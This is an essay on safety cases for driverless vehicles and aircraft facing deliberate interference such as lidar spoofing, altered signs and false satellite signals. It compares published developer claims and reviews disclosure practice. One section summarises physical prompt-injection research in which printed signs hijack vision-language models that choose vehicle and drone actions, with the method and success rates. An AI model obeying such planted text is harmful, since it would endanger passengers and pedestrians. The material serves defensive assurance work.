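The ISA Working Group requires assessors to be demonstrably competent to assess the system, its surroundings and the kinds of argument they will meet, and to bring in specialists where they are not. Its list of matters to consider includes technology, complexity, regulation and potential hazards, but not attackers, so an assessor could go through all of it without noticing a gap in their security knowledge.

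A safety assessor is unlikely to have all the expertise needed to judge this argument, and adding a conventional security auditor may not supply it. Curran and colleagues list separate guidance for auditing vehicle cybersecurity, but someone who audits encryption keys and software updates may know little about how a lidar separates its own pulses from false ones, or how people design stickers to fool a neural network. Those skills are mostly found among researchers who attack sensors.

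Before an assessment starts, developers and regulators could check the proposed team's competence by giving it a short safety case with a few planted flaws, such as tests run on an old software version, tests that used stickers copied from a paper, and a map that lacks the newest signs. If the team approves the case, it needs another member who can find such flaws.

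## Keeping the safety case current when new attacks are published

After an assessor approves a safety case, a newly published attack can make one of its claims false, even if nobody has changed the vehicle. The developer has a duty to analyse the attack once it is published, and also needs a way to notice when a claim has failed on the road.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600's main tool for keeping the safety case current is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain why the threshold is needed. Whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough depends on the other sensors, so the developer has to state the miss rate at which the claim fails. If the measurement crosses that threshold, engineers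 look for the root cause. According to Fratrik and Nneji, they should use what they learn to improve the vehicle, the safety case and the evaluation of risk.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) traces safety performance indicators (SPIs) through the clauses of UL 4600. The safety case must include SPIs (clause 16.1.1), and other clauses cover collecting violations and using them to improve the vehicle. A developer that updates the software must reduce the risks of the update and consider whether the SPIs need updating too, in addition to any repeat assessment. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, such as collisions, which count harm already done. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, may give a warning before harm occurs.

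Ratiu and colleagues point out a built-in weakness of SPIs. A violated SPI means that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. This is likely just after someone publishes an attack that nobody has used on the road.

### Indicators that could register an attack

The invented fleet injures 50 people a year in ordinary traffic, and chance alone typically moves that count by about seven in either direction. One altered junction adds 0.3 injuries a year, too few to distinguish from chance. Forty altered junctions raise the expected count to 62, but a fleet that nobody had attacked would reach 62 in roughly one year in 20. An SPI based on injuries would therefore miss a single altered junction and might miss forty.

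Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, are also an unreliable sign of attacks. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, and the driver of a test vehicle has to notice that something is wrong. If the software mistakes a phantom car for a real one, the vehicle brakes and the log shows an ordinary stop.

Attacks are easier to find when the developer counts sensor disagreements separately at each location. Suppose the lidar reports an obstacle that the camera doesn't on 1 pass in 1,000, and 200 taxis a day pass each of 5,000 monitored spots. Each spot then has an average of 0.2 such disagreements a day. If three in a day trigger an investigation, chance alone produces about six false alerts a day across the city. Raising the threshold to five reduces this to about one every three months. A laser that deceives the lidar, but not the camera, in 5% of passing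 taxis would cause about ten disagreements a day at its spot, enough to reach the threshold of five on 97% of days. In practice, disagreements will cluster at places such as reflective shopfronts, so the developer should compare each spot with its own history.

The table gives some possible indicators. The thresholds are invented.

| Indicator and threshold | Claim it tests | What it could miss |
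|---|---|---|
| Five lidar-camera disagreements at one spot in a day | A false obstacle in one sensor does not cause hard braking | An attack that deceives both sensors |
| Two taxis in a row fail to detect a mapped stop sign | The camera recognises altered signs | A sign missing from the map |
| Any taxi leaves its planned route because of text that neither the map nor road records confirm | Written text cannot divert a taxi | Text that only makes taxis stop |
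| A published attack goes 14 days without a decision on its relevance | The developer analyses new attacks promptly | An attack that nobody has published |

The last one measures the developer rather than the vehicle. This fits Koopman and Kane's definition, which includes the quality of processes. It is also the only one of the four that can reflect an attack before anyone uses it.

Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the SPIs themselves with "meta-SPIs". One detects losses that occur without any violation of a lower-level SPI, which would mean that the early warnings have a gap. Another detects when new violations arrive before staff have finished analysing the last ones. For deliberate interference, a developer could look for gaps before a loss occurs by spoofing one of its own vehicles on a closed track, without telling the monitoring team, and checking whether any indicator responds.

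### Written signs that steer a vehicle

Research on attacks that use written signs is a good test of this process because it concerns a weakness that older vehicles didn't have. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language models used to select a vehicle's or drone's next action. The attacker shows the camera a sign with readable words, without touching the vehicle or its computers. The attacker can send test images to the same model and knows the instructions its developer gave it, but not its internal design.

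The signs were designed in two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases, was told which ones had not affected the target, and built up a list of ten. A search program then tried combinations of phrase and colour, keeping those that worked across many pictures of a scene, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture. The choice of words mattered more than the colours, though colour could determine whether a sign worked. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

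One target was DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. The team also put printed signs in front of a small robotic vehicle while another blocked its path.

| Test | Model | Attacker's chosen answer, no sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, street images not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| DriveLM, street images not used to design the sign | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
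| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |

The column without a sign shows that the sign added only about 18 percentage points for InternVL2.5 in the street images. The robot figures count the model's answers to photographs, so they are not collision rates. A simulated drone did act on its model's answers. It always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous one in 92% of runs with the sign. In one robot test, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision and still chose to move because of the sign.

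*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation without querying the target model, so a developer can't rely on keeping its model private to prevent such attacks. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable devices, including some newer ones, and found that larger models were generally more susceptible. If that holds for vehicles, a developer could weaken its safety case by switching to a larger model.

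### From the paper to a revised claim

Suppose a robotaxi developer uses conventional software for ordinary driving and a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes such as roadworks. Its safety case claims that a taxi responds correctly to temporary signs, and the evidence is 500 recordings of genuine roadworks.

On the day *CHAI* is published, the person responsible for tracking new attacks logs it and alerts both the safety team and the security team, so that neither assumes the other is handling it.

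The next step is to decide whether the attack is relevant. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), Mobileye, which makes driving systems, said that such an attack would matter only if a vehicle relied solely on one model of this kind for sensing and control. Mobileye said its own system combines several models with safety guardrails. An unnamed source at a self-driving company added that these models did not yet control any production car on their own.

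That is a fair reason to doubt that a sign could send a production car into a crowd. But "solely" is too generous a test. A guardrail that prevents collisions may not stop a car from entering a clear but closed street, so a model that only advises can still divert a taxi. The developer's model influences the route, so the attack is relevant.

Burbano and colleagues released their code, which makes the attack quicker to reproduce. The developer designs new signs to attack its own model and tests them on a track, with a blank board for comparison. The model outputs the attacker's chosen answer on 58 of 100 approaches, compared with 3 for the blank board. The taxi acts on that answer in 21 of the 58, turning into a closed lane. It never hits the dummy pedestrian, because emergency braking doesn't use the model.

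The claim about temporary signs is now false, although all 500 recordings are still accurate. The claim that taxis brake for pedestrians still holds, but it needs more tests because 100 approaches without a collision are only enough to support a failure rate below about 3%. The claim that staff can recover a stranded taxi within 20 minutes is in doubt because one sign could divert every taxi that passes.

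That evening, without waiting for a fix, the developer stops the model from changing the route and keeps the fleet away from known roadworks. A taxi that encounters an unfamiliar sign slows down and sends a help request to remote staff. Passengers get a worse service, and the developer has to check that the extra stops are safe.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) reports how well several defences worked on robots that sort objects. Instructing the model to resist malicious text was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A two-stage check was 85% to 100% effective, and masking all text in the image was 100% effective. But masking may stop a robot from doing tasks that require reading labels, and a driverless taxi has to read a road worker's board. Burbano and colleagues make the same objection to filtering out text. They also doubt that vehicles could accept only authenticated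 instructions, because on a public street nobody can list in advance everyone who may need to give one.

Mobileye described another check to Ismail, in which the system gives less weight to a sign that seems new and that other vehicles haven't followed. The first vehicle to arrive has no others to compare itself with, so the check can't distinguish a false sign from a genuine one that went up ten minutes ago.

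The developer settles on an asymmetric rule. Unconfirmed text can make a taxi more cautious but never less. An outside team that knows the rule then designs new signs, and the developer runs 300 approaches on the track. It also repeats the 500 roadworks recordings, since a fix that made taxis ignore genuine signs would be a poor exchange. The revised text might read:

> Written text can make a taxi slow down, stop or ask for help, but it cannot make a taxi speed up, change its route or disregard a sign unless the map or the road authority confirms the text. A team that knew this rule designed signs to defeat the software, and no taxi broke the rule in 300 approaches to those signs. This supports a failure rate of at most 1% for that team's methods. Anyone with a board can still stop a taxi, and the claim about needless stops covers that risk. The developer repeats these tests before changing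 the model and within 30 days of any published attack that uses text in a new way. This claim replaces the earlier claim that taxis respond correctly to temporary signs, which track tests disproved.

The last sentence records the failed claim so that a later assessor can see what the developer believed and why that belief changed.

### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer updates continually with data from operation. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how software could adjust the confidence in a claim. They divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against,

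belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

One example is a detector for traffic cones. The software examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame against the claim if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten are bad, belief is 0.58, disbelief is 0.25 and uncertainty is still 0.17. The software then combines this result with the confidence from earlier tests. It is designed to raise confidence gradually after good results but lower it at once after a violation.

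The demonstration ran in a simulator, where the position of every cone is on record. A real taxi has no such record, so the developer would need a substitute, such as disagreement between sensors. The method also has a more serious weakness against attackers, because months without an attack raise confidence. If nobody held up a false sign all year, confidence that taxis resist such signs could rise even if the claim was false all along. The developer should count only the occasions that test the claim.

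Another approach is to trace which parts of an argument a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built for a nuclear inspection robot, that regenerates part of the argument whenever the results of one verification program change. Engineers still link the results of a second program by hand. The team has designed, but not yet built, stages for operation and later changes, in which software would help classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. The paper cites a survey which found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error. Lee and colleagues add that live data can overwhelm the people maintaining a case, and that common standards and tools are lacking.

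In the taxi example, such a tool could find and reopen every claim that depends on the model when the developer changes the software. It would not have reopened any claims when *CHAI* was published, because no file had changed. Somebody had to realise that a paper about drones and a small robot undermined a claim about roadworks.

This step fits the life cycle that Loba and colleagues propose. Their updates come mainly from field data, but new standards, laws and best practice can also prompt one. Published attacks should be on that list too. After an SPI violation, engineers may only need to adjust an assumption or a threshold, or they may have to change the structure of the argument. The written signs required a structural change, because no threshold would have made the old claim valid.

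### Disclosure and shared warnings

Researchers who find a software flaw often tell its maker privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives makers 90 days to release a fix. This practice doesn't suit perception attacks well, because an attack that uses a written sign may work on models from several companies, so there is no single maker to tell. Retraining and retesting a vehicle could also easily take longer than 90 days.

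Publishing every detail of an attack lets all developers start testing at once, but it gives attackers the same information just as early. The researchers who tested stickers on commercial cars instead agreed not to reveal which result belonged to which car. That protects the owners of the vulnerable model, but other manufacturers can't tell whether they buy the same camera as that model uses.

Industry groups can share such details confidentially. Car makers and suppliers set up one such group, Auto-ISAC, in 2015 to exchange information about cyber threats. A useful warning about a perception attack would name the sensor, the software version, the effect on the vehicle and any remedy that worked. Members would also have to agree that a physical attack, such as a painted board, counts as a cyber threat. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to monitor new threats and report the results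 to the approval authority at least once a year, but an attack that anyone can print could be used long before the next report is due.

Public dates give only a rough idea of how quickly defences follow attacks. *CHAI* appeared in October 2025 and Mobileye's comments in February 2026. Tests of defences followed in August 2026, ten months after *CHAI*, but they were on sorting robots rather than vehicles. A vehicle maker may have acted much sooner without announcing it. Developers could measure the delay by recording when they learned of an attack, when they restricted operation and when the fix reached the last vehicle.

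### Whether to withdraw the vehicles

The strict view is that a vehicle shouldn't carry passengers while an important claim is in doubt. Loba and colleagues write that the argument should never be invalid after deployment. Under UL 4600 the safety case defines acceptable risk, so once the claim that made the risk acceptable fails, the developer can no longer call the vehicle safe by its own standard. Keeping the vehicle on the road also exposes pedestrians to the risk that someone will copy the attack, which they never agreed to.

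Waiting for injuries would be a poor alternative. Koopman and Widen describe the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, as looking for a defect that it can associate with a pattern of losses, and a newly published attack has not yet produced such a pattern.

One argument against withdrawing the fleet is that its passengers still have to travel. In the earlier invented example, human drivers would injure 80 people over the distance in which the taxis injure 50. If every trip moved to an ordinary car, withdrawing the fleet for a month would mean 2.5 more injuries. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the new attack works on the fleet, and that it would then injure five people a month. Keeping the fleet running for that month would add one expected injury, so withdrawal would do more harm. The result depends on how passengers travel instead. Koopman and Widen note that public transport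 is much safer than human-driven cars.

Withdrawing a fleet abruptly can also be dangerous. Groups of robotaxis have become stranded before, once because a concert had overloaded the mobile network. And if any alarming paper could ground a fleet, people who wanted the taxis gone could stop the service by writing one.

These objections count against withdrawing everything at once, but not against restricting the function in doubt. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering speeds and closing areas to grounding the fleet. A developer could restrict the affected function on the day it judges an attack relevant, then give itself a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to reproduce the attack and put a limit on the harm. If it can't do both in that time, or if the tests show that a vehicle may hit someone and no restriction prevents it, the vehicles should finish their trips and stay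 in the depot. The developer should write this rule into the safety case in advance, because once an attack is public, the people estimating that one in five chance will know what each day of withdrawal costs, and this could influence their estimate.

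## What developers have published about deliberate interference

People outside a company rarely see its whole safety case, so they can't check whether it contains an argument about lasers or altered signs. They have to rely on outlines of claims, papers on method, and the voluntary safety self-assessments that the American regulator NHTSA encourages. Aurora, whose driverless trucks haul freight in Texas, has published all three.

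### Aurora's claims about misuse

Aurora's outline has one top-level claim, that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides it into five principles. Uber's self-driving division, which Aurora bought in 2021, used the same five principles in its 2019 framework.

Deliberate interference fits best under the fourth principle of Aurora's safety case framework, "Resilient". *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (Aurora, 2021) says this principle deals with malicious actors and with intentional misuse and abuse. The claim in the online framework is milder, namely being acceptably safe "in case of reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events". *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) places most of Aurora's cybersecurity claims under the same principle.

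Nat Beuse, Aurora's chief safety officer, gave the number of claims under each principle in slides for the MIT Mobility Forum in May 2024. "Resilient" had 79 of the 460 claims, or about 17%, while normal driving had 239. Beuse also listed five questions people might ask about the top claim, including whether the system is vulnerable to misuse or abuse. A later slide about answering questions with evidence repeated three of the five, but left out the question about misuse or abuse.

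The count of 79 doesn't show how many claims, if any, concern deceived sensors. Aurora publishes only the top four levels of its framework, and much of the detail is lower down. For example, the claim that only qualified operators can get the vehicle keys is at the fifth level, numbered G1.4.1.4.2. A claim about false laser pulses could also be at that level.

### Sensors in Aurora's safety report

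The fullest public account is Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), which the company published shortly before it began driverless operations. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, still cites it.

In its report, Aurora describes a threat assessment of its whole system, with a separate threat model for each functional area. Perception is one of those areas, so the assessment ought to include attacks on it. But the protective measures in the report concern software updates, trusted start-up, communication with remote staff and access rights. Aurora doesn't discuss false lidar returns, altered signs or false satellite signals.

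Aurora has also connected its security detection to its fault management system, so a detected intrusion can make the truck pull over. This helps only if the attack is detected, and a lidar that receives a convincing false pulse would probably pass its health checks because it is working normally.

The section on foreseeable misuse has no obvious place for an attacker either. Aurora divides misuse into usability errors, which happen when the design doesn't match what users expect or need, and system design errors, which are flaws in the design or its implementation. Aiming a laser from a bridge isn't a usability error. It might expose a design flaw, but Aurora's listed remedies are training, access controls and continuous testing, with no mention of testing by people trying to deceive the truck. These categories are narrower than the company's 2021 description, which included intentional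 abuse.

Some of the technology in the report could still support an argument about interference. Aurora's long-range lidar, FirstLight, is designed to respond only to its own signals. The company presents this as protection against sunlight and other lidars, but it may also make false returns harder to produce. FirstLight detects objects more than 450 metres away, which a truck at 65 mph covers in about 15 seconds, so there may be time to compare sensors before braking. To claim that FirstLight resists spoofing, Aurora would have to test it against signals designed to imitate its own. Aurora would also have to explain what the truck does when its conventional short- and medium-range lidar detects an object that FirstLight doesn't.

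In a later interview, *Aurora's approach to cybersecurity for autonomous trucking*, Aurora (2025) names sensors among the potential targets for "bad actors". The controls it describes include intrusion detection and cryptographic checks that hardware and software are genuine. Those checks can detect a replaced lidar, but not light that an attacker shines into a genuine one to imitate a reflection.

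If a requirement fails its test at Aurora, the company's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can have the risk resolved or reduced, or can accept it. A risk from spoofed sensors could presumably go through the same process, but Aurora's report gives no numerical limit for judging the board's decision.

### The outside reviews of Aurora

Two outside reviews provide some reassurance about Aurora's general practice. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system in 2024. In June 2026, Edge Case announced that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case against UL 4600 and other standards, and found the case well structured and actively maintained.

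Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims. It chose the sample itself, which is better than letting the developer choose. If it had picked 100 of 460 claims at random, it would have had a 78% chance of missing any particular claim, such as one about lidar spoofing. The announcement doesn't list the sampled claims or mention security. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no influence on its reports.

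### Waymo and Motional

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes attackers more broadly. Waymo's security review considers threats ranging from remote attacks on the whole fleet to physical attacks on one vehicle, as well as passengers and malicious people near the vehicle. People nearby could easily include someone with a laser, but the cybersecurity section doesn't name any attack on perception.

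The main defence Waymo describes is to find the points where someone could access the driving system, then limit their number and function. That works for a data port, which engineers can remove or lock, but not for a camera lens or a lidar window. When the paper was written, Waymo was still changing its hazard analysis to cover cybersecurity risks, and its vehicles had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver. The paper is therefore a poor guide to the company's present analysis.

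Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) covers decisions to release new software. Like *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, it describes methods rather than results. The *Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024) is a template for an argument and contains no evidence about a particular vehicle. It grew out of Edge Case's work with developers.

Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) makes the most direct claim about deliberate interference. Motional, which is developing robotaxis with Hyundai, writes that its vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition during "adversarial interference", so that a single point of failure doesn't create an unreasonable risk. At the time, humans still supervised its Las Vegas service, and the company planned to start a driverless public service later in 2026.

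An assessor would have questions about that claim. Motional doesn't define adversarial interference, so the term may mean network intrusion, deceived sensors or both. An attacker who deceives lidar and camera together has caused more than a single failure. A safe stop may also serve an attacker who wants to block a road.

Motional also describes an emergency braking system that has its own sensors and works independently of the main driving software. This resembles the backup that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It could be good evidence if an attack on the main sensors leaves the braking system's sensors unaffected, but Motional doesn't publish a test of that. Motional's own *Cybersecurity and Safe Driverless Vehicles* argues that security staff must document their assumptions and claims and collect evidence to support them.

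The table compares the main public document from each company. The last column includes reviews that the companies announced elsewhere.

| Document | Claim about malicious acts | Perception attacks named | Attacker stated | Evidence of resistance to perception attacks | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2025 | Every functional area is a potential target | None | Mentions opportunistic attackers, without details | None | TÜV SÜD on safety management; Edge Case on the safety case, with a sample of claims |
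| Waymo, 2020 | The security review covers remote and physical attacks | None in the cybersecurity section | Remote attackers, passengers and people near the vehicle; no skills or equipment | None in the cybersecurity section | TÜV SÜD on remote assistance, including its cybersecurity |
| Motional, 2026 | The vehicle can stop safely during adversarial interference | None | "Outside actors" | None | Mentions independent audits of safety management, without naming the auditor |

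### What silence in a summary can show

A full safety case may cover topics that its public summary omits. Aurora says its framework contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, but its safety report is only 75 pages long. The company could have tested FirstLight thoroughly against spoofing and left the results out of the report.

If 80% of developers who had tested for spoofing would leave those tests out of a public summary, and developers who had not tested would have nothing to include, then a summary that doesn't mention tests is weak evidence that none were done. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the company had tested should lower that only to about 44%. These figures are invented, but the change stays small as long as most companies keep such work private.

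An omission is more informative when a developer seems to be giving a complete classification. Aurora's two categories of misuse suggest that its misuse analysis doesn't cover attackers, though the separate threat assessment may.

The format of these reports may also explain the omission. NHTSA asks developers to address 12 safety topics, and Aurora's appendix matches each section of its report to them. Perception comes under detecting and responding to objects and attacks come under cybersecurity, so a company can write a full section on each without discussing an attack on perception.

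A developer may therefore have a good argument that nobody outside the company can see, but the public documents give pedestrians and road authorities no reason to believe that it does.

### The dispute over disclosure

Developers have a good reason to keep some details private. If a developer reported that a particular sticker pattern defeats a camera, attackers could use the pattern until the developer fixed the weakness. Knowing how many sensors must agree before a truck brakes would also help an attacker decide which ones to deceive.

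In February 2026, Senator Markey asked companies about remote assistance, where staff advise vehicles that need help. He did not ask about lasers or stickers, but the companies' reasons for withholding details show what they consider sensitive. Nuro warned that publishing the requested details could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information. Waymo cited competitive harm and a risk to national security. Tesla, May Mobility and Aurora mainly cited commercial confidentiality. Developers should make clear whether they are withholding information to protect trade secrets, which is legitimate, or to protect passengers.

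The companies still disclosed a good deal in these letters. Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, and that a message typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a vehicle and an American centre. Tesla stated that remote staff could take control only at 2 mph or less and could then drive at no more than 10 mph. Motional and Nuro explained that their vehicles enter a safe state if they lose their connection. This could interest someone with a radio jammer, but it also reassures the public that a vehicle won't keep driving as normal.

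Several companies also wrote that their vehicles will reject unsafe advice from remote staff. Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". This helps protect against someone who breaks into a control centre, but the vehicle detects its surroundings only through its sensors. If someone has created a phantom wall in the lidar data, the vehicle may reject correct advice to drive on. None of the letters covers this case.

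The main objection to secrecy is that it also protects developers that have done no work, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer has withheld a strong argument or never written one. Secrecy may also hinder residents more than attackers, since attackers can buy similar sensors and experiment, while residents usually can't pay for their own tests.

Beuse and Lieu write that every company building this technology should "openly share their safety case". They also oppose making safety cases compulsory, because they fear that companies would then write them to satisfy a regulator instead of examining their own work. Their concern is reasonable, given the Nimrod case. But if disclosure is voluntary, a company can leave out embarrassing results. They propose communicating a safety case through a report that explains the argument, details the claims and puts the evidence in context, so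 that readers don't have to search through thousands of documents. Such a report would do a lot to settle the dispute if it covered deliberate interference.

Interiano offered Markey's office a private briefing on the details that Aurora withheld. A briefing can inform a senator without revealing the details to attackers, and it may be the best way to discuss an unfixed weakness. But it doesn't help the people who share the road with the trucks unless someone who attended can publish a conclusion.

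### What developers could publish safely

A developer could publish enough for outsiders to judge its argument without revealing a working attack. The table shows a suggested split between what to publish and what to withhold.

| Subject | Could be public | Should usually stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks considered | Known types, such as lidar spoofing and altered signs, and the date of the last review | New variants that worked |
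| Attacker assumed | Knowledge, equipment, distance, time and budget | The assumption that the developer thinks is easiest to defeat |
| Tests | Who ran them, how long they tried, what counted as failure and how often it happened | Sticker patterns, signal timings and recordings that would help someone repeat the attack |
| Remaining risk | The limit, the estimate and who accepted it | Exact places where an unfixed attack works best |
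| Response to new attacks | How soon the developer restricts service | The alarm thresholds that an attacker would try to stay below |

Publishing the first row would give attackers almost no new information, because anyone can already read about these attacks, but it would show whether the developer had considered them. The second row would give attackers a rough idea of how much effort on their part the developer has planned for. This is a small disadvantage, but readers can't interpret any of the test results without that row.

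Failure rates are harder to publish safely. If a developer announces that spoofing caused hard braking in 5% of attempts, that may encourage someone to try it. The developer could fix the weakness first and then publish both the old and new rates, since the new rate alone would hide how serious the problem had been. A fixed deadline for publication would prevent a slow repair from keeping the result secret indefinitely.

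A published list of the junctions where an attack works best could help an attacker, but withholding it would leave the people who live beside those junctions unaware of a risk that falls mostly on them. The developer could tell the road authority privately and keep its vehicles away from the junctions until it has fixed the problem. It could then publish how many junctions were affected and how long its vehicles avoided them.

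An outside assessor could check the private material and publish a short statement on each row. For tests, the assessor might confirm that a team with full access to the design spent six weeks trying to deceive the current software, and that the developer's published failure count includes every attempt. The assessor also needs the right to say that the developer has not analysed a known type of attack. Otherwise, readers would again have to guess what a missing entry means.

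Regulators and customers could ask for this information without waiting for a new law. Uber now carries passengers in other companies' driverless vehicles, and its safety guidelines for those companies already include a section on public misuse (Uber, 2025). Markey obtained speeds, delays and staffing numbers by asking for each. Regulators and customers could send a similar letter to ask whether anyone independent of the developer has tried to deceive the vehicle's lidar, cameras and satellite receiver, and when they last did so. A developer could give a date for each or admit that nobody has tried, without revealing how to carry out an attack.

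## How aviation argues against spoofing and intentional interference

Airliners seem to face deliberate interference far more often than robotaxis do. Airlines and regulators have dealt with false satellite signals on many thousands of flights, so their experience is the closest thing to a field test of an acceptable-risk argument. Manufacturers deal with some attacks before an authority approves, or certifies, the aircraft's design, while airlines, crews and air traffic controllers deal with others in flight.

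### The airworthiness security process

RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly publish two standards that describe the manufacturer's part, each under two numbers. DO-326A/ED-202A sets out the process, and DO-356A/ED-203A supplies the methods. EUROCAE explains in its description of the second, *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), that existing safety processes had not had to consider intentional disruption.

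The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts both standards as ways to comply with its rules, though a manufacturer may propose a different one. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) summarises the steps. The manufacturer writes down its assumptions about the outside world, lists the systems and data that need protection, and traces the paths an attacker could take to reach them. It then works out how each attack could affect the aircraft's safety.

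Such an effect is called a threat condition, the deliberate counterpart of a failure condition in ordinary safety analysis. Engineers grade both on the same scale, from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. The manufacturer weighs this severity against the difficulty of the attack, taking existing protection into account. If the risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer adds security measures, checks that they work and repeats the assessment until every remaining risk is acceptable.

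In an invented example, a terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, and someone transmits false satellite signals that shift the calculated position by several kilometres. One threat condition is a false warning, which startles the crew. Another is a missing warning on a night approach among mountains, which could be catastrophic. The attacker needs a transmitter but no access to the aircraft, so the manufacturer can't call the attack very difficult.

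The manufacturer might respond by comparing the satellite position with the inertial unit's, which would catch a sudden jump. But an inertial unit on its own typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so the check has to tolerate that much disagreement, and an attacker who shifts the position slowly enough could stay within it.

The manufacturer also needs evidence that its security measures work. It can assign each measure a security assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. EASA expects a combination of analysis, robustness testing, inspection, review and, "when necessary", tests from an adversary's point of view. This wording leaves room to argue about when such tests are necessary.

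As in ISO/SAE 21434, nobody has to estimate how often attacks will happen. The bigger difference from UL 4600 is that the authority, rather than the manufacturer, makes the final decision on acceptable risk. That decision depends on the type of aircraft. EASA notes that an attack with a major effect might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

### False signals, jamming and the definition

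The process covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses RTCA's definition of the term. In outline, it means a human action that could affect the aircraft by accessing, using, disrupting or modifying information or the aircraft's system interfaces without authorisation. It includes malware and the effects of external systems, but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

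Jamming is therefore outside the definition, which doesn't mention spoofing. A false satellite signal is probably inside it, because the signal makes unauthorised use of an interface (the receiver) and changes information that other systems rely on. The abstract of an earlier edition of ED-203 in GlobalSpec's catalogue supports this reading, since it includes the "logical effects of external systems". The FAA also lists GPS data among the sources of vulnerability. A manufacturer could still object that a radio signal broadcast from the ground is a physical attack, and the definition would be better if it settled the point.

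Leaving out jamming is less serious than it sounds, because ordinary safety analysis already has to consider the loss of satellite navigation, and a jammed receiver produces no position, much as a broken one does. The weak point is the assumption that receivers fail independently, because a jammer can disable every satellite receiver on the aircraft at once, and on every other aircraft nearby.

The same definition would work badly for road vehicles. Laser pulses that imitate a lidar's reflections would probably count as an unauthorised interaction, and a bright light that blinds a camera would probably count as jamming. The definition would exclude stickers on a stop sign, because they involve no electronic interaction with the vehicle.

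### European and American certification rules

EASA put security requirements into its certification specifications in July 2020. They cover large and small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers.

The FAA has no equivalent general rule. Since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787, it has set cybersecurity requirements through special conditions, which are rules written for one design. They generally require the manufacturer to prevent unauthorised access, prevent malicious changes to systems needed for safe flight, and establish procedures that keep the protection working. The FAA issued 68 of them between 2013 and 2022, and estimates that each takes about 170 staff hours.

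In August 2024, the FAA proposed to replace most of these conditions with a standing rule for airliners and other large aeroplanes, their engines and their propellers. The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). In the meantime, the FAA continues to write individual conditions. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) describes one from June, for a modified Dassault business jet.

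The American delay probably makes little difference to new designs, since the proposed rule mostly restates the special conditions. But both systems apply when someone seeks approval for a new design or a change to an old one, so they do little for an airliner approved twenty years ago that now flies through false signals every week.

### The growth of satellite-navigation interference

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, says that jamming reports rose by 67% and spoofing reports by 193% between 2023 and 2025. A year earlier, its director general had said that spoofing rose by 500% between 2023 and 2024 (Nigerian NewsDirect, 2025). If both figures used the same method, spoofing would have risen sixfold in one year and then halved in the next. It seems more likely that the two counts aren't comparable.

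The number of reports also depends on whether crews file them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Events and flights are different units, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many crews don't report interference.

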